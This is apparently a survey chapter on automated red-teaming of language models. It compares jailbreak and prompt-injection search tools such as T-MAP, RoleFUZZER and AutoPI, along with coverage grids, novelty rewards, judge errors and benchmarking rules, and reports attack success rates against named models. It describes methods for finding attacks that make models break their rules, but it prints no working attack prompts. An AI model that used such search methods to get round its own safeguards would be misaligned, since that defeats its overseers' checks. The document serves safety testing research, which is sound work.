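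Before each rewrite, a language model examines why the parent prompt worked and why the prompt in the target cell failed. T-MAP also records which tool calls have successfully followed one another. With 300 prompts in each of five environments, it found complete attacks on an agent using GPT-5-mini for 57.8% of cells, compared with 32.5% for a version modelled on Rainbow Teaming.

Another version refined prompts using feedback from their own runs but did not borrow prompts from other cells. It reached 15.6%, less than half the result of the Rainbow-style version, which borrowed prompts but did not analyse the runs. Borrowing across cells therefore seems to have helped more than this kind of feedback.

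On average, about 37 of T-MAP's 64 cells held a complete attack, but the attacks used only 21.8 different sequences of tool calls. At least 15 cells therefore repeated a sequence already found in another cell. The Rainbow-style version had complete attacks in about 21 cells and used 12.8 sequences, so T-MAP found more sequences, but the ratio of sequences to filled cells was roughly the same. The paper cautions that archive coverage is "not a definitive measure of true diversity", because an attacker could fill many cells by restyling requests for the same sequence.

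### RoleFUZZER

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to coverage-guided fuzzing. It tests whether a model follows the rules of an assigned role when ordinary users pressure it. A tutor, for example, should not give a student the complete solution, even if the assignment is due in an hour. The other roles are a financial advisor, a job interviewer, a villain in a game and a web agent bound by company policies.

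The grid has three dimensions with four categories each, or 64 cells:

- What the user wants: to find information, process information, get instructions or create content.
- How the user pursues it: by being sociable, building shared understanding, managing the system or managing the conversation.
- Which of the role's four principles the user's goal conflicts with.

The first two dimensions come from a published taxonomy based on 1,200 conversations between people and AI systems. A cell counts as covered when a conversation aimed at its principle includes a user turn of the right kind, whether or not the model breaks the principle.

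A campaign tests one model in one role. It has eight rounds of 30 conversations, or 240 in total, with eight turns in each.

1. A planner uses the grid and earlier results to design scenarios, each with a simulated user whose goal conflicts with one principle.
2. A language model plays the user, without access to the judge's scores.
3. A monitor checks that each user turn is plausible, classifies it on the grid and steers the conversation towards the target cell.
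4. The model under test replies, and a judge rates its adherence to every principle as full, partial or clearly broken.
5. After the round, the planner receives the results and designs the next 30 scenarios.

Real users would rarely tune their wording to whatever makes the model fail. Hiding the scores from the simulated user keeps it from doing so, and the search can still use the scores to choose later scenarios.

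The planner divides each round's budget among three kinds of scenario. Under the shares below, poorly covered cells get about 12 conversations in the first round and 7 or 8 in the last.

| Scenarios | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Based on seeds, with no target cell | 15% | 15% |
| Written for poorly covered cells | 40% | 25% |
| Mutated from scenarios that caused failures | 45% | 60% |

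RoleFUZZER shifts from exploring to exploiting on a fixed schedule, like AFLGo's annealing, regardless of how full the grid is. It gives priority to cells with few observations, much as AFLFast favours rarely taken paths. For each cell, it also stores the scenario that led to the worst failure, which corresponds to the stored solution in MAP-Elites.

AFL uses mutation to reach new coverage, but RoleFUZZER uses it to test whether a failure happens again, which helps separate lasting weaknesses from chance failures. Its mutations change how forcefully the user pushes or move the scenario to a different situation, but they keep the same target cell. The planner reaches new cells by writing scenarios from the cells' descriptions. After a scenario had caused a clear breach, 61% of its mutants also caused one when Qwen3-32B played the interviewer, and 86% did when Claude Haiku 4.5 played the villain.

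### Did the grid help?

Ghate and colleagues ran 15 campaigns across five roles and three models. RoleFUZZER reached at least 89% of the cells in every campaign and more than 98% in 12 of them. When the planner wrote difficult users without the grid, the same number of conversations covered only 39–69%. The seed scenarios alone covered 14–41%, but with only about 36 conversations per campaign, so it is fairer to compare them with RoleFUZZER's first 30 conversations, which covered 47–63%.

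This comparison is partly circular, because a planner that isn't given the grid has no reason to fill it. Ghate and colleagues therefore also measured variety without using the grid. They grouped each role's conversations into 32 clusters by embedding similarity. The simulated users reached an average of 27 clusters with the grid and 19 without it. The Vendi score, another embedding-based measure of diversity, was 19% higher with the grid.

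The clusters may partly reflect wording, which would vary more when the planner asks for different kinds of user. The failures, also grouped by embedding, fell into 26% more types, which is a more useful result. It supports using the grid to find a wider range of failures, but doesn't show that the models failed more often.

Another version used the grid but chose target cells at random. In the campaigns where that version passed 90% coverage, it needed an average of 193 conversations, compared with 116 for RoleFUZZER. RoleFUZZER aimed 60% of its scenarios at cells it had not yet covered, compared with 46% for the random version.

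A checklist of cells might have been even faster. If each conversation covered exactly one cell, choosing cells at random would take about 147 conversations on average to reach 58 of the 64, while working through a list would take 58. In practice, one conversation can cover several cells or miss its target, but 91% of RoleFUZZER's conversations reached their target, so a list would probably work well. Mouret and Clune similarly consider MAP-Elites unnecessary when a search can move directly to any cell, because trying every cell would be enough.

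RoleFUZZER's grid therefore contributes most to the breadth of the tests, and a simple sweep through its cells could achieve much of that breadth. Feedback from earlier results is more useful for deciding which cells to test again. These repeated tests can reveal opposite failures under the same instructions. When a player signalled that they wanted to stop, the two open models carried on in 58% and 62% of conversations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped the villain's character in 73%.

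### Categories tried and categories that succeeded

RoleFUZZER's coverage shows which categories the tests tried. A tester can also count the categories in which at least one attack succeeded. A report should give both counts, because tests can try a category without any attack succeeding.

Suppose there are 34 attack techniques, and two testers each find 10 that work. One tried all 34, and the other tried only 12. Both can report success with 29% of the techniques, but only the first has tested all of the other 24. A low success count can mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor, and the number of categories tried helps distinguish the two.

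Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, count successes. Their tool AutoPI searches for prompt injections against agents, using a taxonomy of 34 techniques divided into 132 narrower ones. Its broad mode writes an attack for each of the 132, then reworks those that fail. Its narrow mode only reworks one existing attack. They compared AutoPI with PIMiner, which reuses a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning.

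The table gives results against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a set of 949 test scenarios for agents.

| Attacker | Scenarios with a success | Techniques with a success |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, broad mode | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| AutoPI, narrow mode | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |

The success rates were measured with each attacker limited to the computing that AutoPI's broad mode used, but the technique counts come from runs in which the other two attackers had more. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's broad mode but used far fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A model trained only on those attacks might learn little about resisting other techniques.

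AutoPI builds its attacks from the same taxonomy that is later used to measure their variety, which could partly explain its lead. To reduce this risk, Damianakis and Psounis had every successful attack labelled from its text, without using the technique the attacker had intended. They also compared samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI still led, with 22.9 techniques to PIMiner's 20.4, but the gap was smaller because many of AutoPI's extra techniques succeeded only rarely and a small sample misses them.

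Measuring variety with embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy, gave a less clear result. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were about as varied as AutoPI's by one embedding model and more varied by another. On the scenarios that AgentDojo's own attack had failed to break, AutoPI's attacks were more varied by both models. The evidence that AutoPI finds more techniques is therefore stronger than the evidence that its attacks are more varied in general.

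AutoPI also stops at the first success in each scenario, so the order in which it tries techniques affects the count. A technique with no successes may have failed every time, or AutoPI may rarely have tried it.

Separating the two counts makes the published results easier to compare:

| System | Units | Share tried | Share with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 100 cells | 100% | About 92% on two Llama models |
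| QDRT | 154 cells | 96–98% | No single figure, since the QD-score adds up harmfulness |
| T-MAP | 64 cells | 100% | 57.8% on average |
| RoleFUZZER | 64 cells | 89% or more | No single figure, since it reports failures by cell and principle |
| AutoPI, broad mode | 34 techniques | No separate figure | 91% |

### Missing categories

Someone has to think of a grid's categories, whereas a program's edges are already in its code. A search can therefore reach 100% coverage of the grid and still miss every kind of attack that the grid's designers left out.

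Omissions can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose it resists three techniques in 90%, 85% and 40% of scenarios. A tester who leaves out the third will report the model's lowest resistance rate as 85% instead of 40%. Samvelyan and colleagues list their fixed categories as a limitation, and Ghate and colleagues note that their taxonomy was not designed to capture everything that puts pressure on a role's rules. The taxonomy has no dimension for emotion, for example.

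Defenders of grids can reply that a search without one also leaves things out, but less visibly. Anyone can read a grid's list of categories, notice that one is missing and add it. A grid also makes the search try techniques it might otherwise neglect. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique, so the unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

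RoleFUZZER partly guards against missing categories by using 15% of its conversations for seed scenarios with no target cell. Clustering failures by embedding might also reveal a group that the existing categories don't describe. Neither method is guaranteed to find a missing category.

The choice of categories also affects the coverage percentage. If nine prompts fill a 3-by-3 grid, coverage is 100%. Splitting each attack style into two gives 18 cells, and the same nine prompts fill at most nine of them, or 50%. Coverage figures from different grids are therefore not comparable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different taxonomy could change their scores and leave measuring this effect to future work.

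### Misplaced inputs

Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before rewriting the prompt. This removes one source of error, but the rewritten prompt may not fit the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues checked the risk categories with a classifier, which counted an attack as successful only if the response violated the category assigned to its cell. Of the attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, 95% passed. They did not check the attack styles in the same way.

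Classifying the inputs afterwards can overstate coverage when a single input is enough to cover a cell. A RoleFUZZER campaign has up to 1,920 user turns. If the monitor misclassified one in twenty turns in a campaign of that length, 96 labels would be wrong, which is more than the number of cells. Some of those labels could mark an untested cell as covered.

Human checks suggest that the problem is limited. In 94.5% of cases, annotators accepted that the simulated user had reached the intended kind of interaction. Requiring several conversations per cell would reduce the effect of the remaining errors. Ghate and colleagues, for example, leave out cells with fewer than three conversations when they map failure rates.

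### Full coverage and safety

Even a correctly filled cell holds only one of many possible prompts, so a model can learn to refuse that prompt and remain vulnerable to others in the same category. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the attacks in 12 of their archives. The success rate of attacks in three other archives, also made before the training, fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the trained model, with the same categories, the new attacks succeeded in 39% of cells.

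Code coverage has the same limit, since a fuzzer can run a buggy line of code many times without triggering the bug. Coverage is more useful for finding gaps, because a cell with no tests provides no evidence. For a cell with tests, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests. Divided evenly, RoleFUZZER's 240 conversations would give each cell fewer than four. If a model fails in 20% of the conversations in a cell, four independent conversations have a 41% chance of showing no failure.

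## Embedding distance and novelty as coverage

A fuzzer can measure coverage without a list of categories by using an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The fuzzer can then apply TensorFuzz's distance rule to these vectors instead of to a network's activations. Because the embeddings come from a separate model, the tester doesn't need access to the internals of the model under test.

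### How the threshold sets the number of regions

The usual distance is based on the angle between two vectors:

```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)
distance(a, b)   = 1 − similarity(a, b)
```

The fuzzer measures the distance from each mutant to its nearest seed and keeps the mutant if that distance is greater than a threshold L. Each kept prompt then stands for one covered region.

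Suppose four prompts arrive in order. Prompt A asks for help with fraud through role play, B is a paraphrase of A, C makes the same request as a hypothetical question, and D asks for private information. Their distances are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.05 | | |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | |
| D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

If L is 0.1, the fuzzer keeps A, C and D, so the prompts cover three regions. If L is 0.3, it keeps only A and D, so the prompts cover two. Both thresholds separate prompts by subject, but only the lower one also separates them by attack style.

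Nobody knows the total number of regions, so this gives a count and not a percentage. Wang and colleagues, who developed QDRT, also object that the threshold is hard to choose, because the search rejects good attacks if it is too high and fills the pool with similar ones if it is too low.

*QD-Rec* (2026), a search for varied recommendations, uses embeddings only to find the stored entries nearest to a new one. A language model then judges whether the new entry differs from them, instead of a fixed threshold. If it does, it joins the archive; otherwise, it has to beat its nearest neighbour on quality. A fuzzer could do the same with one extra call per mutant to a model other than the one under test.

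### The Vendi score

A tester can also measure variety without a threshold. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define an effective number of distinct items in a set of n texts:

```
K(i, j)     = similarity between texts i and j
Vendi score = exp( − Σ λ × log λ )
```

The values λ are the eigenvalues of K/n. They add up to 1, and each is the share of the set's variation that lies along one independent direction. Their Shannon entropy is −Σ λ log λ, the same measure Entropic uses to set energy. For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

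| Two texts | Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 and 0 | exp(0) = 1 |
| Partly similar | 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | exp(0.56) = 1.75 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | exp(0.69) = 2 |

The four prompts above have a Vendi score of about 2.2, because B adds almost nothing and C adds only a little.

The score is better for reporting on a finished set than for deciding which texts to keep, because adding a text can lower it. Two unrelated texts score 2, but adding a copy of one lowers the score to 1.89 because the set becomes less balanced.

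Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of this kind on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how different the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Averaged over the three tests, the rank correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.82 for a measure based on each text's nearest neighbour. They advise against the most common measure, the average distance between all pairs, and recommend the nearest-neighbour measure for detecting the number of topics, the test closest to what a fuzzer needs. But the results changed with the embedding model, and attack prompts are usually longer and stranger than Wikipedia sentences.

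### Rewarding novelty during a search

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, made novelty part of the reward for a model trained in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Their method has no seed pool. It uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write attacks, adjusting the model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. Without a reward for novelty, such an attacker tends to find a few prompts that work and repeat them.

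The reward adds together the toxicity of the target's response, a bonus for randomness, and two novelty terms. One compares word sequences with those in earlier prompts. The other, cosine novelty, compares embeddings:

```
novelty(x) = 1 − average similarity between x and earlier prompts
```

(Hong and colleagues use the negative of the summed similarity, which has the same purpose.)

They compared this attacker with one trained without the novelty reward, one rewarded for drawing varied responses, and two methods that prompt a model without training it. On GPT-2, the curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic responses as the other trained attackers, but its prompts were more varied. On two models trained to follow instructions, its prompts were again more varied, and they also drew toxic responses more often. Raising the attacker's sampling temperature increased variety too, but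 much less than rewarding novelty did.

It also found 196 prompts for which the classifier labeled Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses toxic. The model had produced no such responses on an earlier benchmark. The four examples in the main text are weak evidence of real failures, because all are harmless questions that drew polite, muddled objections. The classifier gave these objections toxicity probabilities of 51% to 94%, so the search apparently found some new ways to cause classification errors.

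Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiveR-CT* that when the history is long, one more prompt hardly changes the average, so the attacker can keep collecting the reward by repeating an unusual prompt. They therefore average over only the 16 most similar earlier prompts.

Suppose the history holds 1,000 prompts, and a new prompt has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The table shows the new prompt's novelty as the attacker repeats it.

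| Copies already in the history | Average over all | Average over nearest 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.886 | 0 |

DiveR-CT had a rescaled Vendi score of 0.110, compared with 0.076 for curiosity-driven red teaming, when both methods had an attack success rate of about 87%. An attacker trained only for success scored 0.010. The nearest-neighbour rule may explain little of DiveR-CT's lead, though. In a separate comparison, replacing that rule with an average over the whole history lowered DiveR-CT's score only from 0.123 to 0.117, well within the variation between runs.

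*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that is closer to a fuzzer. It starts from a curated set of seeds, uses a language model to write new prompts for each of six threat categories, and mutates the results. It keeps mutants that either make the target's behaviour worse or introduce a new variation. The second condition resembles AFL's retention rule.

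The search also requires the whole set of prompts to reach a diversity score of at least 0.7 and to produce a failure in at least 80% of the threat categories. With equal query budgets against GPT-OSS-20B, it found 47 failures that experts confirmed, compared with 23 for the automated attacker AdvPrompter, 18 for known templates, 12 for human experts and 5 for random prompts. The system also has its own seeds and detectors, so the comparison supports the whole system more than it supports novelty in particular.

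### Species instead of grid cells

Embedding distance can also guide the choice of parents. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, sort prompts into groups, called species, as the prompts arrive rather than defining the groups beforehand. The search usually picks both parents from one species but combines prompts from different species when progress stalls. It stops using a species that has gone seven generations without improving.

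They compared two ways of measuring the distance between prompts. One uses embeddings. The other uses a model that estimates whether one text implies another, and two prompts are close if each implies the other. They combined each measure with two rules for grouping prompts into species. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close to that species' best member. Under the density rule, it can join through a chain of neighbours, so two distant prompts may share a species.

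These choices had a large effect on how 3,139 prompts from earlier runs were grouped. With embeddings, the density rule made 167 species, and 1.7% of their members were off topic. With the implication measure, it made 10 species, one of which held 96% of the grouped prompts. Chains of loosely related prompts had joined unrelated subjects, and 81% of members were off topic.

Shelar and Desell then ran each version ten times against Llama-3.1-8B, with 2,000 evaluations per run. A moderation model scored the responses from 0 to 1. The table gives the median over runs for the 50 highest-scoring prompts.

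| Search | Score of the best 50 | Species at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, density rule | 0.80 | 55 |
| Embeddings, leader rule | 0.69 | 89 |
| Implication, density rule | 0.80 | 2 |
| Implication, leader rule | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| No species | 0.60 | none |

The search with two species did as well as the one with 55, so the number of species is a poor indicator of how well a search performs. The density rule's lead is also uncertain. The 95% interval for its advantage is −0.11 to 0.22 for embeddings and just below zero to 0.32 for the implication measure.

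The species did affect which topics the strong prompts covered. Among the prompts scoring above 0.9, the embedding version with the density rule had 21 species on 20 topics. The implication version had 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics, and 34 of them came from one seed about attacking databases. But the best prompts became more alike over time in every version, and neither grouping rule consistently slowed this.

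### Embedding the prompt or the response

Shelar and Desell note that a distance between prompts does not establish that the model behaves differently on them. The two can easily come apart:

| Mutant | Prompt distance | Response distance |
|---|---|---|
| New subject and style, usual refusal | Large | Small |
| One phrase changed, new kind of failure | Small | Large |

A rule based on prompts keeps the first mutant and discards the second, while a rule based on responses does the opposite. The second mutant is more useful for finding failures.

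Prompt embeddings have the practical advantage that the fuzzer can compute them before it queries the target. *MIRROR* (2026), a search for attacks on agents that retrieve documents, also rejects repeated prompts before they reach the target, but it counts two prompts as the same only if they are identical apart from capitalization, spaces and punctuation. This strict rule saves few queries, but it lets through a mutant with one changed phrase, which a wide embedding threshold would reject untested.

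Responses vary from run to run, so one may look new by chance. Refusals also mention the subject of the request, so a refusal about fraud and one about privacy may have distant embeddings even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a paper on creative writing, measures how far a response is from the closest of several reference responses that the base model gave to the same prompt. A fuzzer could similarly collect a few ordinary refusals to each harmful question and measure how far each new response to that question is from the closest refusal. Because the responses being compared answer the same question, differences in subject would have little effect on the distance. The distances among the refusals would show how much variation to expect by chance.

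In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the attacker rewarded for varied responses produced less varied prompts than the curiosity-driven one. They explain that the first attacker could keep reusing prompts as long as the responses differed. But they measured only the variety of the prompts, so the result doesn't show which reward found more kinds of failure.

### Gaining distance through irrelevant wording

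A search rewarded for distance can raise its reward by adding text unrelated to the attack. Suppose a mutant adds a paragraph about cooking to prompt A, and its vector lies halfway between A's and that of an unrelated text. Its similarity to A is 0.71 and its distance is 0.29, so a fuzzer with L at 0.1 would keep it. The fuzzer could keep mutants with added paragraphs about football or gardening for the same reason.

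In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way for an attacker to raise its measured diversity, and they introduced a penalty for long prompts. They also ran curiosity-driven red teaming against GPT-4 Turbo and report that the attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye", even though they scored as varied on the metrics.

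Their own attacker writes a series of attacks for each goal and earns a reward when an attack differs from the most similar earlier one. They remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, since the goals already vary, and compare what remains. Suppose the first number in a vector describes the subject and the second the style. The vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of −0.28 and look very different. Without the first number, they are identical, so the second attack would earn no reward for novelty.

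| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Series of attacks, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The untrained attacker had the most varied prompts, but almost none of them worked. A search therefore needs some condition besides novelty, and the choice of condition matters. Beutel and colleagues multiply their rewards together, so a novel prompt that fails gets almost no reward. Zhao and colleagues set minimum levels for harmfulness and fluency and treat all prompts above them equally, which leaves the attacker free to pursue variety.

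Either condition on harmfulness, used as a retention rule, would share GPTFuzzer's weakness against a model that refuses nearly everything. A minimum fluency requirement avoids this weakness, but it won't exclude a well-written paragraph about cooking.

A relevance check could help keep attacks on their original goal. Beutel and colleagues reward the first attack in each series for staying close to an example of the goal. Even so, only 3% of the attacks from their multi-step attackers achieved the specific goal they had been given, while around 80% drew a response that the moderation model flagged. The attackers had mostly drifted to whatever would be flagged. Asking a language model whether the prompt still makes the original request would probably be a stronger check than embedding similarity.

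Another remedy is to group the failures instead of the prompts. If three prompts with different padding all produce the same harmful answer, they count as one type of failure. RoleFUZZER's evaluation grouped failures this way. Grouping failures gives a better final count, but it can't guide a search that hasn't yet found a failure.

### Novelty compared with categories

Wei, Chen and colleagues roughly compared the two kinds of coverage by removing the minimum level for either diversity or categories while keeping the limit of 1,000 prompts.

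| Version | Failures | Categories with a failure | New attack patterns | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 | 0.81 |
| Categories only | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Diversity only | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 | 0.78 |

With diversity only, the search found more failures and more new patterns than with categories only, but it missed four of the six threats. Its diversity score barely fell, so a tester looking only at that score would not have noticed the missed threats. The two scores seem to measure different things, and the full version used both.

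These figures need caution because the diversity score may include syntax and logic as well as meaning, rather than embedding distance alone. The categories-only version also reached four categories, although its 80% minimum required five. Either the search didn't strictly enforce the minimum, or something else went wrong in that run.

Wang and colleagues test the retention rule more directly. GFlowNets, their strongest baseline, stores a new prompt for further training only if its wording and its embedding are both far enough from those already stored. In one ablation, they kept the training method but replaced this store with a grid of risk categories and attack styles. Coverage and QD-score both rose on three small models. However, they measured both scores on that grid, which favours the search that used it. An embedding-based score would have favoured the original store. A fair comparison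 would count types of failure with a measure that neither search had used.

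## Judge errors, equal budgets and when to stop testing

A count of failures is only as accurate as the judge that identifies them, and in GPTFuzzer the judge's false positives also become seeds.

### How false positives fill the seed pool

Yu and colleagues trained GPTFuzzer's judge, a small classifier, on ChatGPT responses they had labelled by hand, and checked it on 1,540 others. It marked 94.12% of successful attacks as successes (its true positive rate), along with 2.71% of failed attacks (its false positive rate). GPT-4 was a less accurate judge, with rates of 92.47% and 8.24%, and took 87 minutes, compared with 37 seconds for the classifier.

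Real successes were common in that test. The published figures imply that they made up about 35% of the responses, and at that rate 95% of the responses the judge marks as successes are real. Suppose instead that only 1% of 10,000 mutants succeed:

```
real successes marked     = 100 × 0.9412    = 94
failures wrongly marked   = 9,900 × 0.0271  = 268
share of marks that are real = 94 / (94 + 268) = 26%
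```

The judge is the same in every row below. Only the real success rate changes.

| Real success rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of marked successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 34.7% | 95% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 79% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 2.8% | 3% |
| 0% | 2.7% | 0% |

GPTFuzzer's retention rule makes the problem worse in multi-question mode, because one success in 100 questions is enough to keep a template. If the judge's errors are independent, a mutated template that never works has a 94% chance of at least one false success, which would make it a seed. In single-question mode, a search against a model that never complied would stop at a false success after 37 queries on average.

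Real searches may do better than this, because a short, clear refusal is easier to classify than a muddled answer. The verdict-guided search in the NeuronFuzz experiments ran 100 rounds per question and recorded a success on only 4% of questions, so its judge probably had a false positive rate far below 2.71% on GPT-OSS-20B's refusals. But if a template's wording leads the model to write responses that the judge misclassifies as successes, its mutants will often do the same, and a bandit rule will then select that family of templates more often.

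### Recent checks of judges

Judges disagree widely on the same responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared a dedicated safety classifier and three general language models with human labels on 596 responses. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it marked as harmful were harmful. For the general models, 81% to 94% of the responses they marked were harmful, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. At these rates, in a set containing 100 harmful responses, the classifier would mark about 117 responses as harmful, including false positives, and the general models would mark between 6 and 80. The choice of judge alone could therefore change an attack's reported success rate more than tenfold.

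*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. The responses came from five attacks on four open models. People confirmed that 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. Four widely used judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip at telling the harmful responses from the harmless ones. They would do better on all of a model's responses, because the first judge had removed the plain refusals, but a success-only fuzzer keeps the same kind of responses that remained here.

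The paper also warns about false positives in Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a prompt. With that many attempts, the judge will label some harmless responses harmful by chance. A fuzzer has the same problem, and it also mutates the prompts that produced the mislabeled responses.

Another question is whether a harmful answer must be correct to count as a success. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAV, which splits a response into steps, checks each step by web search, and checks that the order makes sense. Among multi-step responses that earlier datasets had counted as successes, SEAV rejected 15 of 68 from the GPTFuzz dataset (22%) and 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench (51%), but none of 77 from a third dataset. Nobody independently determined whether SEAV or the original labels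 were right where they disagreed.

Wu and colleagues also tested 154 responses in which models gave a deliberately wrong answer instead of refusing. Five other judging methods passed between 57% and 96% of them, and SEAV passed 42%. But on 262 ordinary responses with human labels, SEAV was about as accurate as StrongREJECT, an older judge.

Whether a wrong answer should count as a successful attack depends on the purpose of the test. A model that gives false instructions has failed to refuse, but it has not helped the user much. A tester should choose one definition of success before the search starts, because the verdicts steer the search towards whatever the judge accepts.

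### Second judges and repeated runs

SEAV costs about $200 per 1,000 responses, so using it on all of GPTFuzzer's 50,000 queries would cost about $10,000. It is much cheaper as a second judge that checks only the responses the first judge has marked. In the example with a 1% success rate, checking those 362 responses would cost about $72, compared with $2,000 for all 10,000.

The benefit of a second judge depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose both have the same error rates. If their errors are independent, the second judge keeps 89 real successes and 7 false ones, so 92% of the remaining successes are real. If it repeats half of the first judge's false positives, it keeps 134 false ones and the share is 40%. If it is no better than chance on responses that the first judge marked, the share stays at 26%. The results of *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that the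 less favourable cases are realistic.

Asking the same judge again helps less, because repetition removes random errors but not errors the judge makes every time. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave ten harmful verdicts in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the attacks. With the judge's temperature set to zero, its verdicts no longer varied, so repetition changed nothing. The prompt sets were small, with only ten prompts in some tests.

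Sending the prompt to the target model again tests whether the prompt works reliably. Retesting each marked mutant once would add only 362 queries to the original 10,000. But a prompt that works half the time will fail half of its retests. A fuzzer could keep such a prompt and use its success rate over several runs as the reward.

For the final report, both *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend multiplying the reported success rate by the share of marked successes that are real. The tester needs to measure that share by hand on a sample from the search itself. In the 1% example, the reported rate is 3.6%. Multiplying it by the 95% share from the validation set gives 3.4%, while multiplying it by the correct share of 26% gives 0.9%.

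### Rules for a fair comparison

Software researchers had already found that comparisons of fuzzers can easily mislead. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers and found a problem in every evaluation. They then tested whether the problems mattered, using more than 50,000 hours of processor time on experiments that mainly compared AFL with AFLFast.

| Shortcut | Result with the shortcut | Result without it |
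|---|---|---|
| One run of each fuzzer on nm | AFL about 1,200 crashing inputs, AFLFast about 800 | Medians of 30 runs: AFL 400, AFLFast about 1,250 |
| Stopping after 13 hours on gif2png | AFL 0, AFLFast nearly 40 | After 24 hours: AFL 39, AFLFast 52 |
| Using only an empty seed on nm | AFLFast more than 1,000 | With a small real file: AFL 23, AFLFast 24 |
| Counting "unique" crashes in cxxfilt | 57,142 | 9 separate bug fixes |

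Klees and colleagues recommend repeating runs and applying a statistical test, giving fuzzers long and equal running times, trying several sets of seeds, and counting real bugs. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) quantifies their advice as 30 runs of 24 hours each, and notes that none of the studies it lists used 30 runs. *Magma* (2020), a benchmark of known bugs, adds that every fuzzer should start from the same inputs.

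Even when fuzzers start from the same seeds, the choice of seeds can favour one of them. *Fuzzing* (2022), a study of how benchmarks affect rankings, found that AFL's rank improved and LibFuzzer's got worse when the seeds covered more code. This is a reason to repeat the comparison with different sets of seeds.

### Applying the rules to language models

Thirty runs of GPTFuzzer's 50,000-query search would take 1.5 million queries per method, more than most testers can run. Fewer runs can still be informative, but there is a minimum. The Mann–Whitney test, which Klees and colleagues recommend, compares the ranks of the results. With three runs per method, its two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10, even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other. With five runs per method, it can fall to 0.008.

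Equal budgets are also harder to define, because mutation and judging can require model calls too. Yu and colleagues used more than 300 million ChatGPT tokens to develop and test GPTFuzzer. Suppose two fuzzers each send 100 queries to the target. One replaces words from a synonym list and judges responses with a small local classifier, so it makes only 100 calls to large models. The other generates each mutant with a language model and uses a judge that needs eight calls per response, as SEAV does on average. It makes 100 calls for mutation, 100 to the target and 800 for judging, a total of 1,000. A report should give both the number of target queries and the total number of model calls.

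The seed templates may work without fuzzing. When Yu and colleagues tried their 77 human-written templates unchanged, the best one succeeded on 99 of 100 questions against both ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B. A fuzzer that started from these templates and reported 99% on either model might have contributed nothing. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template succeeded on only 20 questions, which left far more room for improvement.

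A comparison therefore needs a baseline that spends the same budget on the original seeds. It should resend them when the budget allows, because a prompt that failed once may succeed on another try. The fuzzers should also start from the same seeds, since changing only the starting templates raised GPTFuzzer's average from 22 queries per question to 359.

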